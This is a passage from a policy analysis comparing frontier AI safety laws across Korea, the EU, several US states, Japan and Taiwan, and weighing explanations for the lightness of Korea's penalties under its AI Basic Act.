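Japan was the original model of the developmental state, and Taiwan built its chip industry around a government research institute. The American states in the table have no tradition of state-led planning. The EU is harder to classify, since France once planned its economy too, but the EU's AI law comes from institutions that mostly write rules for a shared market.

| Place | Developers covered | Main duties | Independent audits |
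|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet conditions on technology and risk | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, send results to MSIT | Not required |
| EU | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, guard against cyberattacks | Not required every year; the Commission can evaluate models itself |
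| California | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and model reports, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and model reports | Not required |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Required every year from 2028 |
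| Japan | No special group | Cooperate with government policy | Not required |
| Taiwan | No special group | None that bind developers directly; the government must follow principles and classify risks | Not required |

In November 2026, ZDNet Korea described the spread of these laws as a shift from voluntary promises to legal duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that Illinois was the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

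Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed that December, resemble the promotional chapters of Korea's law. Japan has a basic plan and an AI headquarters under the prime minister. Its government can investigate misuse and advise companies, but it cannot fine them under the Act. Taiwan put its science council, which also funds research, in charge. Neither law has anything like Article 32, Korea's safety duty for the largest systems.

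| Place | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 24 hours in a draft notice that MSIT had not finalised by late October 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000), after an ignored order |
| EU | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
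| New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Japan | None | None |
| Taiwan | None | None |

For a developer with annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU, $1 million in California and about $20,000 in Korea. So the American states, which have no planning tradition, also chose fines that the largest developers could easily afford. California's attorney general can at least go to court over a first violation, without first issuing an order and waiting for the company to ignore it.

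### How much seven laws can prove

The three places with a planning tradition have the three lightest penalties in the table of fines. A random shuffle of the six penalties would produce this result only one time in twenty. But that calculation treats the six laws as independent, and New York rewrote its law to follow California's. Counting those two as one case raises the chance to one in ten, which is weaker evidence that planning explains the light penalties.

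The choice of places matters more, because the tables leave out governments that decided not to pass a general AI law. Park lists Britain, Switzerland, Israel and the US federal government among them. None is a developmental state like Korea, and none has fines under a general AI law, so adding them would largely remove the pattern. China would not fit the pattern either, because its government directs industry far more than Korea's does and still has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Those rules are partly about political control, so they are weak evidence of how China would treat a dangerous model, but they show that state planning and compulsory AI rules can coexist.

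Timing also separates Korea from its neighbours. Korea passed its law in 2024, when it had the EU's AI Act as a model and Korean civil society groups were demanding duties for companies. Japan and Taiwan passed theirs in 2025, when many governments were becoming more cautious about regulation. The comparison fits the idea that planning states prefer to promote AI and guide companies informally, but it can't show that planning caused the light penalties.

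### American trade pressure

The United States has pressed Korea over its technology rules, and this pressure can be costly. In a joint statement in November 2025, the American and Korean governments promised that Korea's digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. In April 2026 a group of US lawmakers wrote to the Korean embassy to demand an end to what they called discrimination against Coupang. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Korea's treatment of American companies had affected talks on a tariff agreement.

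The American complaint about the AI rules is similar. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, commented on MSIT's draft decree in 2025. It argued that a threshold based on training compute would mostly cover American developers and leave out their Korean and Chinese competitors. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model that took far less compute to train. CCIA warned that such a rule could break Korea's commitments under its free trade agreement with the United States and at the World Trade Organization.

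MSIT accepted only some of CCIA's requests. It kept the compute threshold and still applies the safety duty to whole AI systems, although CCIA wanted the duty to cover only the underlying models. CCIA also asked MSIT to move all the conditions for the duty from its guidelines into the binding decree, and the final decree does contain the conditions on technology and risk that narrow the duty. CCIA wanted at least six months without enforcement, and preferably a year, and MSIT granted at least a year.

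MSIT had already proposed a grace period in the September 2025 documents that CCIA was answering, and Korean companies wanted one as well, so the grace period is not clear evidence of CCIA's influence. CCIA also said that the safety requirements for the largest systems were "not onerous" and matched what the industry already did voluntarily. It objected mainly to the threshold.

The dates also make trade pressure a poor explanation for the small fine. Parliament set the maximum in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House and began the tariff dispute. American software companies had lobbied on the law as early as 2021, but Park does not list lower fines among their requests, which concerned definitions, reporting, ethics committees and explanations of AI decisions.

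The Coupang case shows that a Korean regulator can resist this kind of pressure. In *Korea privacy chief vows to fight SK Telecom suit*, Lee (2026) reports that Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy commission, promised in January 2026 that the investigation would ignore the company's nationality. Five months later the commission imposed the record fine. It could credibly answer the charge of discrimination because it had already fined SK Telecom, a Korean company, 134.8 billion won for a smaller leak. MSIT has no such defense under Article 32, because every fine for breaking the safety duty would fall on an American company as long as the threshold covers only American models.

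### The turn to lighter rules in 2025

Park gives more weight to a worldwide shift away from strict AI regulation. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025. In November the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Korean officials who had copied Europe now worried about being stricter than everyone else.

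This explains MSIT's behaviour in 2025 quite well, especially its narrow reading of the high-impact rules. But like trade pressure, it came too late to explain the fine. It is also a less convincing explanation for frontier AI, where rules elsewhere were getting stricter. California passed its law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

The EU drew the same distinction. It postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but on 2 August 2026 it began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, with powers to investigate and fine, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026). MSIT suspended penalties for both kinds of AI, but developers of general-purpose models in Europe also had a grace period, because their duties began a year before the EU could fine them. Korea will be clearly more lenient only if its grace period lasts well beyond January 2027.

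Kyoungjin Choi, the Gachon University law professor, told 이 and 남 that the European rules would have little immediate effect on Korea, but the government might consult the EU's detailed standards when it amends the AI Basic Act. If it does, the EU's fines for general-purpose models would be more useful to copy than its definition of high-risk AI.

### No Korean developer to protect

No Korean company had a model near the compute threshold when the Act took effect, which is a problem for the simplest version of the historical explanation, that the ministry kept sanctions light to protect Korean companies. A ministry with only that aim could have supported a very large fine for breaches of Article 32, since only foreign companies would have paid it. The ministry might have held back because it hoped one of its own state-backed models would cross the threshold later, or because it feared an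 American reaction.

Korea's light sanctions seem more likely to result from Parliament's decision to set one maximum fine for the whole Act than from the planning tradition. The same limit applies to a start-up that forgets to label a picture and to a company that releases a frontier model without testing it. Thousands of Korean companies had reason to oppose a large fine for labelling mistakes. A separate, larger fine for Article 32 would have cost them nothing, but only civil society groups had much reason to ask for one. Their attention was mostly on hiring, policing and other uses of AI that affect people's rights.

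A jurisdiction can have strict rules even if it lacks local developers. The largest models come mostly from American companies outside Illinois, yet Illinois requires audits and the EU has the heaviest fines in the table. Lawmakers in both places wanted to control frontier developers in particular. In Korea, the frontier duty was a small part of a law that parliament passed mainly for other reasons.

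The government's new frontier programme could produce a Korean model above the threshold as early as 2027, and how MSIT treats that model would help distinguish between these explanations. If trade pressure has been the main restraint, enforcement should become stricter, because the American complaint of discrimination would be weaker once the rules also applied to a Korean model. If the main restraint is the ministry's stake in Korean AI, enforcement should stay lenient towards a model it has funded.
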